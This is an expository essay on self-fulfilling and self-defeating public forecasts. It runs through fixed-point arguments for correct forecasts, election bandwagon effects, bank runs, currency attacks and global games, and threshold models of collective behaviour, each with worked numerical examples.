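Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster can make a perfect private prediction, because they wanted to isolate the difficulty that publication adds. They argued that such a forecaster must know how growers form their expectations and act on them, since the price depends on both even without a published forecast. He therefore knows enough to work out how growers will react to his own forecast. To publish a correct one, he only needs a solution to R(P) = P.

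### Why a solution exists

A square graph can show the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis. Both axes run from k, the lowest possible value, to K, the highest. The outcome equals the forecast at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

At the left edge the forecast is k, and the outcome cannot be lower than k, so the curve of R starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is K, and the outcome cannot be higher than K, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast.

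Let g(P) = R(P) − P. Then g(k) is zero or positive and g(K) is zero or negative. If R is continuous (has no jumps), so is g. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that goes from positive to negative equals zero somewhere in between, so there is a forecast P\* with g(P\*) = 0, which means R(P\*) = P\*.

Without limits on the outcome, even a continuous curve may never meet the diagonal. Suppose that unions always win a wage one dollar above the published forecast. The curve then runs parallel to the diagonal and never meets it. But if employers cannot pay more than $50 an hour, the curve has to flatten out, and it meets the diagonal at $50.

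Grunberg and Modigliani also covered forecasts of several quantities at once, using a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. Brouwer proved that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it is. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity matters because turning a ring about its centre, for example, can move every point. With one variable, the theorem reduces to the argument about the diagonal.

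Suppose that growers can switch land between wheat and maize. A high maize forecast draws land away from wheat and raises the wheat price, and a high wheat forecast does the same for maize. If the published forecasts are W for wheat and M for maize, let the prices be

- wheat: 8 − W/2 + M/4
- maize: 4.5 − M/2 + W/4

The forecasts W = $6 and M = $4 both come true. If the economist publishes $6 for wheat but $2 for maize, wheat sells for $5.50. So whether a wheat forecast is correct depends on what he publishes about maize.

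Buck thought the theorem relied on Morgenstern's repeated corrections, and that a correct public forecast is possible provided those corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood the theorem, though they called the mistake "admittedly tempting". Suppose, for example, that publishing a forecast of P leads to a price of R(P) = 15 − 1.5P. A forecast of $7 then leads to a price of $4.50, forecasting $4.50 leads to $8.25, and forecasting $8.25 leads to about $2.63. Each correction lands further from $6, even though a forecast of $6 would be correct as soon as it was published.

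### Simon's election

In an election, the published forecast is often a poll. A *bandwagon effect* is a shift of votes towards the candidate or party that is ahead, and an *underdog effect* is a shift towards the one that is behind. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes the first to voters using a mental shortcut and the second to a concern for fairness. Researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are, but Simon's argument does not depend on their size or on which is stronger.

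Suppose a candidate would get 46 per cent of the vote with no published forecast or with a published forecast of a tie. With a bandwagon effect, she loses a fifth of a percentage point for every point by which the forecast puts her below 50. With shares written as decimals, R(P) = 0.46 + 0.2(P − 0.5). With an underdog effect of the same size, she gains a fifth of a point instead, so R(P) = 0.46 − 0.2(P − 0.5).

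| Published forecast | Result with a bandwagon effect | Result with an underdog effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 44% | 48% |
| 45% | **45%** | 47% |
| 46% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| 46.7% | 45.3% | **46.7%** |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |

A forecast of 46 per cent is correct if the pollster keeps it private, but slightly wrong in both cases if it is published. To find the self-consistent forecast under the bandwagon effect, the pollster solves P = 0.46 + 0.2(P − 0.5), which gives 0.8P = 0.36 and P = 45 per cent. The equation for the underdog effect gives 1.2P = 0.56 and P = 46.7 per cent, to one decimal place.

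These two equations also give the error of a forecast that isn't self-consistent. If the pollster publishes a number one point away from the self-consistent forecast, his error is 0.8 points with the bandwagon effect and 1.2 points with the underdog effect. In the wheat market, where growers react more strongly in the opposite direction, a forecast a dollar away from $6 turns out to be $1.50 wrong. Bandwagon reactions therefore make the error smaller than the forecast's distance from the self-consistent value, and underdog reactions make it larger.

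### When the response jumps

The proof fails if the curve of R has a gap where it would have crossed the diagonal. Suppose people vote when they think few others will, so that turnout is 60 per cent if the published forecast is below 50 per cent, and 40 per cent otherwise. Every forecast below 50 per cent is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no forecast is correct.

The forecaster can still be right on average. If he tosses a coin to choose between publishing 50 and a number just below it, his average forecast and the average turnout are both almost exactly 50, although each forecast misses by about ten points. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated (right on average, in a precise sense) no matter how abruptly people react, provided that the outcome stays within fixed limits.

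A jump does not always rule out a correct forecast. If turnout stays at 60 until the forecast reaches 70 and then falls to 40, a forecast of 60 comes true, because the curve crosses the diagonal before the jump. An upward jump can never rule out a correct forecast, because the curve has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and an upward jump cannot take it there. Only abrupt reactions against the forecast, such as voters staying at home when they expect a high turnout, can leave no correct number to publish.

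Simon's critics attacked his use of continuity. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert pointed out in 1982 that a vote share is not a continuous quantity. Harel illustrates this with a town of ten voters, where a candidate can get 20 or 30 per cent of the vote but not 25. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, concluded that Simon had misapplied Brouwer's theorem. According to Harel, one of their points is that voters hear rounded numbers and react to 42.8752 per cent exactly as they react to 43, so their response changes in steps. Simon replied the same year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

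The cosmologist John Barrow called Simon's argument mathematically invalid in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf wrote in a review that this criticism "completely misses the point" about self-consistent prediction. Barrow (1998) replied in a letter, *In short*, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

Barrow is right about the theorem, but the error is usually tiny. If the actual result is the candidate's share on the smooth curve, rounded to a whole number of votes, then the published self-consistent forecast misses by at most half a vote. Rounding the forecast also does little harm. With the underdog effect, if the pollster publishes 47 per cent instead of 46.7, the candidate gets 46.6, which newspapers round to 47.

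The objection matters more in a very small electorate, or when the question is who will win. Suppose 11 voters dislike a foregone conclusion. If they hear that a candidate will get five votes or fewer, they give her six, and if they hear that she will get six or more, they give her five. A forecast of five votes is off by only one, but every possible forecast gets the winner wrong. There are only two possible winners, with nothing in between, as with Holmes's two stations.

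Harel thinks prices also break the continuity condition, and cites Richard Henshel's observation that shops charge $39.99 instead of $40 because they believe many customers balk at the higher figure, so sales drop abruptly at $40. This alone does not put a jump in R, because those customers are reacting to the price in the shop, not to a forecast. If buyers want 100 lamps at just under $40 and only 80 at $40, any supply between 80 and 100 sells at about $40, so the curve of R has a flat stretch there instead of a gap. But the growers' reactions could cause a jump. If they treat a forecast of $5.99 as poor and one of $6 as good, and plant much more when they read $6, the price drops suddenly just where the solution used to be.

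So a correct forecast may still exist even without continuity. Harel concludes only that each case has to be examined.

### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but Perdomo notes that the 1954 papers did not address how to find it efficiently. The forecaster also has to know how many people believe him. In the wheat example, the correct forecast is $6 if all the growers believe him, but $5.20 if half ignore him. If a fraction w of the growers believe him and the rest always expect $10, the self-consistent forecast is (8 + 10w)/(2 + w) dollars.

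If he thinks 80 per cent of the growers believe him, he publishes $5.71. If only 60 per cent do, the price is $5.29, and his forecast is 42 cents too high. Some growers will then trust him less next year, which changes the correct forecast again.

Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that a good private forecaster already knows all this is weaker than it looks. An economist may have learned from decades of harvests that growers expect last year's price to continue. But no economist announced a forecast in those years, so the record contains no evidence of how growers respond to one. He could learn that only by publishing forecasts and watching what happens.

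Basing a forecast on more data can also make a correct one impossible. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only "a very narrow class of data", even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

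This could happen, for example, in an invented wheat market where dry and wet years are equally common. If merchants don't know in advance which kind of year is coming, wheat sells for $7 in a dry year and $5 in a wet one. If they know, they import wheat before a dry year and export it before a wet one, and the price is $6 either way. An economist knows which kind of year is coming from a confidential weather report.

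If the forecaster publishes $7 before dry years and $5 before wet ones, merchants can infer the weather from his forecast, and the price is $6 every time. If he publishes the same forecast every year, merchants learn nothing, the price is $7 or $5, and his forecast ignores what he knows. He therefore cannot publish a correct forecast that uses his weather report. If he ignores the report, he can announce that the price will be $7 or $5 with equal probability, and over many years this will be correct. Limits and continuity in the price alone do not guarantee a correct forecast that uses the report, because merchants react to what the forecast reveals as well as to the number in it.

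### Forecasts repeated over time

In 1964 the economist Kurt Rothschild studied what happens when a forecaster publishes every year. He used the cobweb model, in which growers plant according to recent prices and so tend to alternate between growing too much and too little. According to Palacio-Vera, Rothschild found that if the market is stable and every public forecast is perfect, the price swings less and less until it reaches equilibrium. He also found that if the forecasts are less than perfect, the price never reaches equilibrium, whether or not people fully believe them.

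The wheat market behaves similarly if half the growers believe the forecast and the other half expect last year's price. Starting from $10, perfect forecasts give prices of $5.20, $6.16, $5.97 and $6.01, approaching the $6 equilibrium. If the forecaster is 50 cents too high every year, the price settles at about $5.92, only eight cents below equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera built a model in which the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe him. Each member of a large group decides whether to cooperate, for instance by saving water in a drought, by comparing the share of others she expects to cooperate with her own threshold. People called hermits save water if they expect the share to be below their threshold, because then the reservoir is in danger. Trackers save if they expect the share to be above it, because they don't want to make the effort alone. After each round, people compare what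 they expected with what happened and correct some or all of the error.

Suppose everyone is a hermit and the group is in equilibrium when 60 per cent save water. If people expect only 50 per cent to save, 70 per cent do. They then correct three-quarters of their error and expect 65 per cent, so 55 per cent save. The share saving next moves to 62.5 per cent and then 58.75 per cent, and the swings keep shrinking. But if people correct the whole error each time, the share swings between 70 and 50 per cent for ever. Adding trackers reduces the swings, and Palacio-Vera finds that the group settles fastest when hermits and trackers are equally numerous.

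With enough hermits, a public forecast of 60 per cent will therefore come true in the end even if few people believed it at first, because experience brings them to 60 anyway. The forecaster no longer has to meet one of Grunberg and Modigliani's requirements, but the forecast is correct only once the group has settled. Palacio-Vera adds that the group must have a single equilibrium, which his linear assumptions guarantee in the model, and must reach it before circumstances move it.

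When everyone is a tracker, whatever people expect on average happens, so a private forecaster has no such stable level to predict. Partial belief can also make a public forecast wrong. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster announces that seven-eighths of the group will cooperate, knowing that the true figure will be half of what he publishes. Seven-sixteenths cooperate, as he privately forecast.

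From this, Palacio-Vera concludes that Grunberg and Modigliani's results are valid only in groups with a significant proportion of hermits. That conclusion is too strong, because the proof requires only that the reaction function be bounded and continuous, which can be true of trackers as well. For example, if the outcome is always half the published figure, then R(P) = P/2, and a forecast that nobody will cooperate comes true, though a water company would probably not want to publish it. Hermits do make a difference, because their reactions correct errors that would otherwise persist.

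### Reactions outside the theorem

Harel sorts self-defeating reactions into three grades. If people are not trying to make the forecast false, he calls their reaction "weak" when it is predictable and "strong" when it is not. If they are trying to make it false, he calls the reaction "vicious", whether or not it is predictable.

The wheat growers react weakly to the forecast, as people do in most examples in the literature. Harel argues that even weak reactions may rule out a correct forecast, because votes and prices move in jumps. Most of these cases still come close enough to meeting the theorem's conditions for a nearly correct forecast to exist. The exceptions are cases where people react abruptly against the forecast, as in the turnout example.

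Strong reactions are unpredictable because people are creative. Harel quotes the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that innovative reactions cannot be predicted by definition, "not even by a 'Master Algorithm'", because otherwise people would already have used them. Harel's own example is the engineer who deflects the asteroid. He concludes that no correct public forecast is possible in such cases, because nobody can define R.

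This conclusion is too strong. If nobody can write down R, the forecaster cannot calculate the right number, but one may still exist, and he may publish it by luck. Harel accepts that creativity is a problem for private forecasts too, since people can invent things without having heard any prediction. Grunberg and Modigliani had set that problem aside by assuming a perfect private forecaster.

The asteroid example would be difficult even if the physicist could foresee the engineer's invention perfectly. If he announces that the asteroid will hit, the engineer gets to work and it misses. If he announces that it will miss, and everybody believes him, nobody builds anything and it hits. Both unconditional forecasts fail. He can still publish the conditional forecast that the asteroid will hit unless somebody deflects it, which is also the more useful warning.

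The theorem does not cover vicious reactions, as Grunberg and Modigliani knew. They compared these to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin before the other chooses. Harel turns this into a two-stage game. A scientist publishes a number, and then an agent who controls the outcome, and who gains only if the scientist is wrong, picks a different number, so no published forecast can be correct. On the graph, the agent deliberately makes the curve jump over the diagonal.

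Grunberg and Modigliani thought that such behaviour "does not seem to be empirically important". Harel disagrees, and imagines a ministry whose chief economist sets the price of wheat by predicting how much growers will supply. The growers want a higher price, so they produce less than predicted, accept a loss for one season, and use the shortage to argue that the price was too low. Harel suggests that firms may do the same under real price controls, and mentions the shortages that followed price caps on food in Hungary.

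The evidence for this is thin. A price cap makes a product less profitable, which is enough reason for firms to produce less of it, and Harel admits that other explanations are possible and that firms would hide a deliberate shortage. He also assumes that his agent completely controls the outcome, which few real groups do. If hostile growers could move the wheat price by at most 20 cents, they could always make the economist's published forecast of $6 wrong, but never by more than 20 cents.

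## What happens when several different forecasts would each come true?

Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem allows for more than one self-consistent forecast, and Merton's bank had two, failure and survival. Economists call this *multiple equilibria*. A forecaster may know everything about the bank's finances and its customers' needs and still not know whether it will fail, because that depends on which forecast people believe.

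### A bank with two correct forecasts

The standard model of bank runs comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). Diamond later explained it with a numerical example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007). Each of 100 people has $1 to invest in a project that pays $2 after two years but returns only the original dollar if stopped after one. They know that 25 of them will need their money after a year, but not which 25.

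Anyone who invests alone gets $1 if he is unlucky and $2 if he is not. A bank can soften the bad luck by promising $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If only the 25 in need do so, the bank pays out $32 and leaves $68 in the project, which grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the other 75. The average payment is $1.68, compared with $1.75 without the bank, but sufficiently cautious people prefer the bank, much as they buy insurance.

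The bank cannot check who needs the money, so the 75 who are able to wait can also withdraw early. Their best choice depends on how many others they expect to withdraw.

| Expected early withdrawals | Left for each person who waits | What the 75 do | Actual early withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | wait | **25** |
| 40 | $1.63 | wait | 25 |
| 56 | $1.29 | wait | 25 |
| 57 | $1.26 | withdraw | 100 |
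| 79 | nothing | withdraw | 100 |
| 100 | nothing | withdraw | **100** |

Only forecasts of 25 or 100 withdrawals would come true. A forecast of 40 is too high, because people who can wait are not frightened into withdrawing. A forecast of 99 is one too low, because everyone withdraws if they believe it.

If everyone runs, the first 78 people in the queue get $1.28 each and the rest get almost nothing. All 100 would have done better if only the people in need had withdrawn, but, as at Merton's bank, nobody gains by waiting while the others run. The bank could prevent this by promising only $1 for early withdrawals, because the people who wait would then always get $2. But people can get $1 early or $2 later without a bank, so Diamond and Dybvig conclude that deposits made safe from runs in this way provide no service.

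### What deposit insurance changes

A forecast that 25 people will withdraw comes true if the depositors believe it, and with deposit insurance it comes true even if they don't. If the government guarantees the promised payments, someone who can wait expects to get $1.81 by waiting and $1.28 by withdrawing, whatever the others do. The response function is then 25 for every forecast, so a forecast of 100 no longer comes true.

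The government can make this promise without a large reserve because it can levy taxes. If all 100 people withdrew, the bank would owe $128 but have only $100, and the government could tax the missing $28 back from them. In the model it never has to, because nobody runs on the bank once the promise is credible.

A bank can also announce that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals, which leaves enough for everyone who waits. This works as well as insurance if exactly 25 people need their money. If the number varies from year to year, the bank will sometimes turn away people in real need, and Diamond and Dybvig show that insurance can then do better. But insurance also has a drawback. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* points out that a bank with calm depositors can take excessive risks without fearing a run.

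### Sunspots

Without insurance, something has to lead the depositors to one expectation or the other. Diamond and Dybvig suggest a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". Economists now use *sunspot* for any public signal that has no bearing on the underlying situation but determines the outcome because people expect it to.

Suppose depositors all believe banks fail whenever astronomers count more than 150 sunspots. On such a day each depositor expects the others to withdraw their money, so he withdraws his too. A statistician would find that sunspot counts predict bank failures, and his forecasts would be correct as long as people kept the belief.

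Diamond notes that a sunspot can start a bank run only if nearly all depositors see it and believe that the others see it. A newspaper story about a weak bank can therefore cause a run even if many readers know the story is wrong, because they may expect other readers to act on it. For the same reason, he suggests that a bank should have a large lobby, so that a queue doesn't stretch into the street, where passers-by might take it for a run.

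A published forecast can also act as a sunspot, as the forecast of the economist with worthless theories in effect did when it ruined Smith's bank. The credibility condition is also weaker here than it first appeared, because a depositor who thinks the forecaster is a fool may still withdraw his money if he thinks other people believe the forecast.

### Attacks on currencies

A government that pegs its currency promises to keep it at a fixed rate against another. Speculators who expect the government to break the promise sell the currency, hoping to buy it back for less. The central bank can resist by spending its foreign reserves or raising interest rates, but both are costly.

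Earlier economists had explained speculative attacks on currency pegs as the market's response to pegs that were bound to collapse anyway. *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (Obstfeld, 1984) showed that an attack can also break a peg that could otherwise have lasted forever, if people expect the government to act in certain ways afterwards. In a model from *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld, 1995), high unemployment can make such a crisis possible, because it makes high interest rates harder for the government to bear. Speculators then have more reason to think that the government will abandon the peg.

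Eichengreen and Wyplosz (1993) applied this reasoning to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of pegs that came under attack in 1992. Some governments were enduring austerity to qualify for the planned monetary union, which required that they had not devalued. An attack that forced a devaluation could disqualify a country. Its government would then have no reason to continue austerity, and its looser policy would justify the attack.

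These models divide currency pegs into three groups. Some are so weak that speculators attack them regardless of what they expect others to do, and some are so strong that an attack is pointless. A peg in between falls if speculators expect it to fall and survives if they expect it to survive. The models do not predict which will happen, so they do not clearly show whether a policy such as taxing speculation would make attacks less likely.

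### Global games

In 1998 Morris and Shin argued in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* that both outcomes are possible only if, unrealistically, all speculators know exactly how strong the peg is and know that the others know it too. If each has a slightly different estimate, only one outcome remains. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced such models, called *global games*, in 1993.

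The simplest version uses two numbers. The first, θ, is the strength of the peg, meaning the share of speculators who must attack to break it, so a peg with θ = 0.3 falls if at least 30 per cent attack. A peg with θ of 0 or less falls without an attack, and one with θ above 1 survives any attack. The second, c, is the cost of attacking as a fraction of what a successful attack brings in. With c = 0.4, an attacker gains 0.6 if the peg falls and loses 0.4 if it doesn't, so he should attack if he thinks the chance of a fall is at least 40 per cent.

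Suppose now that each speculator's estimate of θ is wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, and that he has no other information. He can then reason as follows:

1. Anyone whose estimate is below 0.02 thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that θ is below 0, in which case the peg will fall by itself. He attacks whatever the others do.
2. Everyone can work this out. If θ is really 0.1, a tenth of the estimates are below 0.02, and a tenth of the speculators is just enough to break that peg. So every peg with θ up to 0.1 will fall.
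3. Anyone whose estimate is below 0.12 now thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that θ is below 0.1, so he attacks too. This brings down slightly stronger pegs, and the argument repeats.

The same reasoning applies starting from the highest estimates. Anyone whose estimate is above 1.02 thinks the peg is probably too strong for any attack to break, and stays out. Without those speculators, pegs with θ above 0.93 survive, so people with estimates slightly below 1.02 stay out too.

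| Round | Everyone with an estimate below this attacks | Pegs up to this strength fall | Everyone with an estimate above this stays out | Pegs above this strength survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Limit | 0.62 | **0.60** | 0.62 | **0.60** |

The two sides meet at θ = 0.6, so every weaker peg falls and every stronger one survives. If speculators had known θ exactly, a peg with θ = 0.5 could have either fallen or survived.

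The limit can also be found directly. Let θ\* be the strongest peg that falls, and x\* the estimate at which a speculator is just willing to attack.

- When the true strength is θ\*, the share of speculators with estimates below x\* must be exactly θ\*, because that share is just enough to break the peg. The chance that any one estimate is above x\* is therefore 1 − θ\*.
- A speculator whose estimate is x\* must think that the chance of a fall is exactly c. The peg falls if θ is at most θ\*, which means that his estimate is too high by at least x\* − θ\*. The chance of an error that large is the same 1 − θ\*.

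So c = 1 − θ\*, which gives θ\* = 1 − c. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so with c = 0.4 it is 0.6 even if the estimates are almost perfect.

Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that speculators don't have to be capable of all this reasoning, because a much simpler rule leads to the same action. Each speculator takes his own estimate as correct, treats every possible share of attackers as equally likely, and does what pays best on average. The chance that at least θ of the others attack is then 1 − θ, so he attacks if 1 − θ is at least c.

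Policies now have predictable effects. If a tax raises the cost of attacking from 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5, which saves pegs between those values. Sunspots also no longer affect the outcome, since Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, found that there is still only one outcome even if speculators can see them.

But the single outcome may not be good. In Carlsson and van Damme's original example, two investors each earn θ if both invest, while one who invests alone earns θ − 1. With θ = 0.3, both would gain by investing together, but each stays out because the threshold for investing is 0.5.

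### What a precise public forecast does

The argument so far assumed that speculators had only their private estimates. Suppose that the central bank also publishes an estimate of θ, which everybody sees. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, give the condition for a single outcome when both kinds of error follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If σₓ is the typical size (standard deviation) of the private errors and σ_z that of the public one, there is a single outcome, whatever number the bank publishes, if and only if

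σₓ ≤ √(2π) × σ_z², where √(2π) is about 2.5.

If private estimates are typically wrong by 0.1, the public estimate must typically be wrong by at least 0.2 for there to be only one stable outcome. Suppose attacking still costs 0.4 and the bank publishes an estimate of 0.6. If that estimate is typically off by 0.25, only pegs with θ below about 0.62 fall. If it is typically off by 0.1, there are again two stable outcomes, and speculators may bring down practically every peg with θ between 0 and 1 or practically none.

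This happens because a public estimate helps each speculator guess what the others think. Private estimates differ, so a speculator who relies on his own cannot be sure what the others will do. When they all rely on the same published number, they can predict one another well enough for either expectation to be self-fulfilling. An analyst who knew θ and c could correctly predict in private whether a peg would survive, but publishing an accurate estimate of θ could make that prediction unreliable.

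Keeping the central bank silent may not help, because prices are public too. Angeletos and Werning add a financial market in which speculators trade on their private estimates before deciding whether to attack. The better their estimates, the more the market price reveals about θ, and its accuracy improves fast enough to make several outcomes possible again. Better private information has the opposite effect in Morris and Shin's model. Angeletos and Werning had in mind Argentina in 2001, where investors closely watched the forward price of the peso and the decline in bank deposits in the months before the crisis. They admit that their result depends on how private information enters the price. If the price always contains some error of its own, very accurate private estimates can lead to a single outcome again.

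In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) listed this among the criticisms of their approach, along with the difficulty of identifying private and public signals in real life. Without measuring these signals, nobody can check whether a real market meets the condition.

### Do real runs follow bad news?

Harrison writes in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* that experiments have strongly supported the global-games prediction. This is encouraging evidence that people switch at a threshold, but laboratory conditions favor the theory because the experimenter sets the strength of the regime and the errors in each participant's information.

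Outside the laboratory, the main objection is that runs and attacks happen to banks and currencies that were already in trouble. Diamond and Dybvig contrast their model with an older view, which the economist Irving Fisher put forward in 1911, that depositors run to limit their losses because the bank's assets have lost value and no longer cover its debts. If that is right, a forecast of failure is correct for the ordinary reason that the forecaster noticed the losses.

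The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the theory of bank panics rests more on myths about American banking than on its history. Its main example, drawn from the historian Barrie Wigmore, is the panic of 1933. People feared that the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, would devalue the dollar, so they withdrew their money, even from banks they considered sound, to exchange it for gold. They were reacting to a likely change in policy and had no need to worry about what other depositors would do. One episode cannot show how most runs begin, but it does show that a run on a healthy bank need not be a self-fulfilling prophecy about that bank.

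The evidence on currencies gives more support to self-fulfilling attacks. In *Speculative Attacks on Pegged Exchange Rates*, Eichengreen, Rose and Wyplosz (1994) compared economic conditions around crises with those in calm periods in 22 countries between 1967 and 1992. For the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, they could not rule out that there were few significant differences between crises and calm periods. If weak economies had caused the attacks, we would expect clear differences. But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and speculators may have foreseen problems that the statistics did not yet show.

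The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 fits both accounts. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for about $100 billion more the day after, when regulators closed the bank. More than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to worry that others would withdraw their money first. The losses were real, but other American banks with large losses on bonds survived that spring.

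Global games explain why evidence of this kind rarely settles the argument. If there is a threshold, the banks and pegs that fall are always the weaker ones, as the critics expect, but some of them would have survived if nobody had run. With c = 0.4, for example, a peg with θ = 0.5 falls every time, although it would hold if fewer than half the speculators attacked. To refute the self-fulfilling account, the critics would have to show that the failed banks were not just weak but too weak to survive even if their depositors had stayed calm.

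## How can expected turnout decide the actual turnout?

In Diamond's example, every depositor who can wait withdraws once he expects 57 withdrawals. People in a crowd differ widely in how many others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed that small differences in these numbers can determine whether one person takes part or everyone does.

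### Granovetter's two crowds

A person's *threshold* is the number (or share) of others who must join in before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a riot. Each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, so cautious people wait until enough others have joined, while someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone. Strikes can work the same way, and so can leaving a boring lecture, which nobody wants to do first.

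Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, these two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person would still break the window, but nobody else would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters.

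The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter says newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He warns against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

Knowing the threshold of everyone in a city wouldn't solve the forecaster's problem either. Suppose 1 per cent of the inhabitants have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nothing happens. Another 14 per cent contain exactly one person with threshold 0 and nobody with threshold 1, so only that person riots. The same city can therefore have a quiet evening and a large riot in the same week without anyone's attitudes changing.

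### Announcing the turnout

Granovetter's rioters react to what they see, but a forecast lets people react to what they expect. Suppose that everyone in the second crowd believes a published forecast and joins if it is at least as high as their threshold. If the forecast is 1, only the person with threshold 0 joins. If it is 100, everybody joins, and nobody regrets it, because even the person with threshold 99 finds 99 others there. Either forecast comes true if it is published. If the forecast were kept private, people would react only to what they saw, and the correct prediction would be one rioter.

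In the first crowd, only a forecast of 100 comes true. If the forecast is 40, the 41 people with thresholds from 0 to 40 join.

A forecast of 2 is enough to set off the second crowd, since three people then join and the riot grows from there. Most crowds would need a bigger push. Granovetter also considered normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is 10, the response function gives these results for a crowd of 100:

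| Forecast | Number who join (rounded) | Curve of R compared with the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | meets it |
| 5 | 2 | below |
| 10 | 7 | below |
| 14.4 | **14.4** | crosses it upwards: the tipping point |
| 20 | 31 | above |
| 30 | 69 | above |
| 100 | **100** | meets it |

The *tipping point* is the level of expected participation above which turnout exceeds expectations and below which it falls short. If the crowd meets every week and people always expect the same turnout as the week before, a first forecast of 20 leads to turnouts of 31, 73 and then 100. A first forecast of 10 leads to turnouts of 7 and then 4, and soon only one person comes.

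A forecast of 14.4 is also self-consistent but is no use to a forecaster. The curve is so steep there that each person he adds to the forecast adds more than two people to the turnout, so any small mistake grows from week to week.

If thresholds vary slightly more, a large riot occurs without a forecast. Granovetter found that when their standard deviation passes about 12.2, the two lower crossings merge and vanish, and the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100. A forecaster who estimated the standard deviation at 12 when it was 12.5 would predict a handful of rioters and see almost everyone riot.

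Thresholds are hard to measure that precisely, because people reveal them only by acting. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted birth control. Dozier estimated thresholds from the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used them to predict adoption in the other five. Where the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods. Where they explained more than half, his predictions were far better, and many were almost exactly right. Granovetter advises caution, since some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women decided.

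The economist Thomas Schelling developed similar *critical-mass models*, in which an activity sustains itself only if enough people take part, and set them out in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Granovetter took the idea of thresholds from Schelling's earlier work on why neighbourhoods become racially segregated. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's examples included faculty seminars, volleyball games, jaywalking and applause, and his main finding was that several levels of participation may be stable. A seminar can therefore fail even if all its members would have kept attending a full one.

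Granovetter asked what turnout a crowd reaches if it starts with nobody taking part, while Schelling looked for every level of turnout that would last once reached. A forecaster needs Schelling's answer, because a forecast that people believe can bring turnout straight to a level it would never have reached one person at a time.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups to look for a tipping point. In each round, the computer paired the players, showed both members of a pair the same face, and paid them if they gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one. The old name survived when confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, but at a quarter or more, most of the other players switched.

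The 25 per cent figure is specific to this game. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they risked only a few failed matches by switching. A protester may risk prison, and some protesters will risk more than others, so the tipping point for a protest could be much higher or lower.

### Revolutions that surprise everyone

People who dislike their government often hide it, so nobody can see how many others might join a protest. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this *preference falsification* and used it to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. In his model, people gain from publicly siding with the stronger party but dislike hiding what they think. Each person joins the opposition when he expects it to be large enough, and those who hate the government most will join at the smallest expected size.

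Kuran gives numerical examples in which nobody opposes the government openly at the start:

- In one country, a revolution is impossible. Whatever share of the public people expect to join the opposition, fewer do.
- In another, the tipping point is 50 per cent. If people expect more than that, opposition settles at 80 per cent.
- In a third, the tipping point is 20 per cent, and above it everyone ends up in opposition.

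An observer who counts demonstrators sees the same calm in all three.

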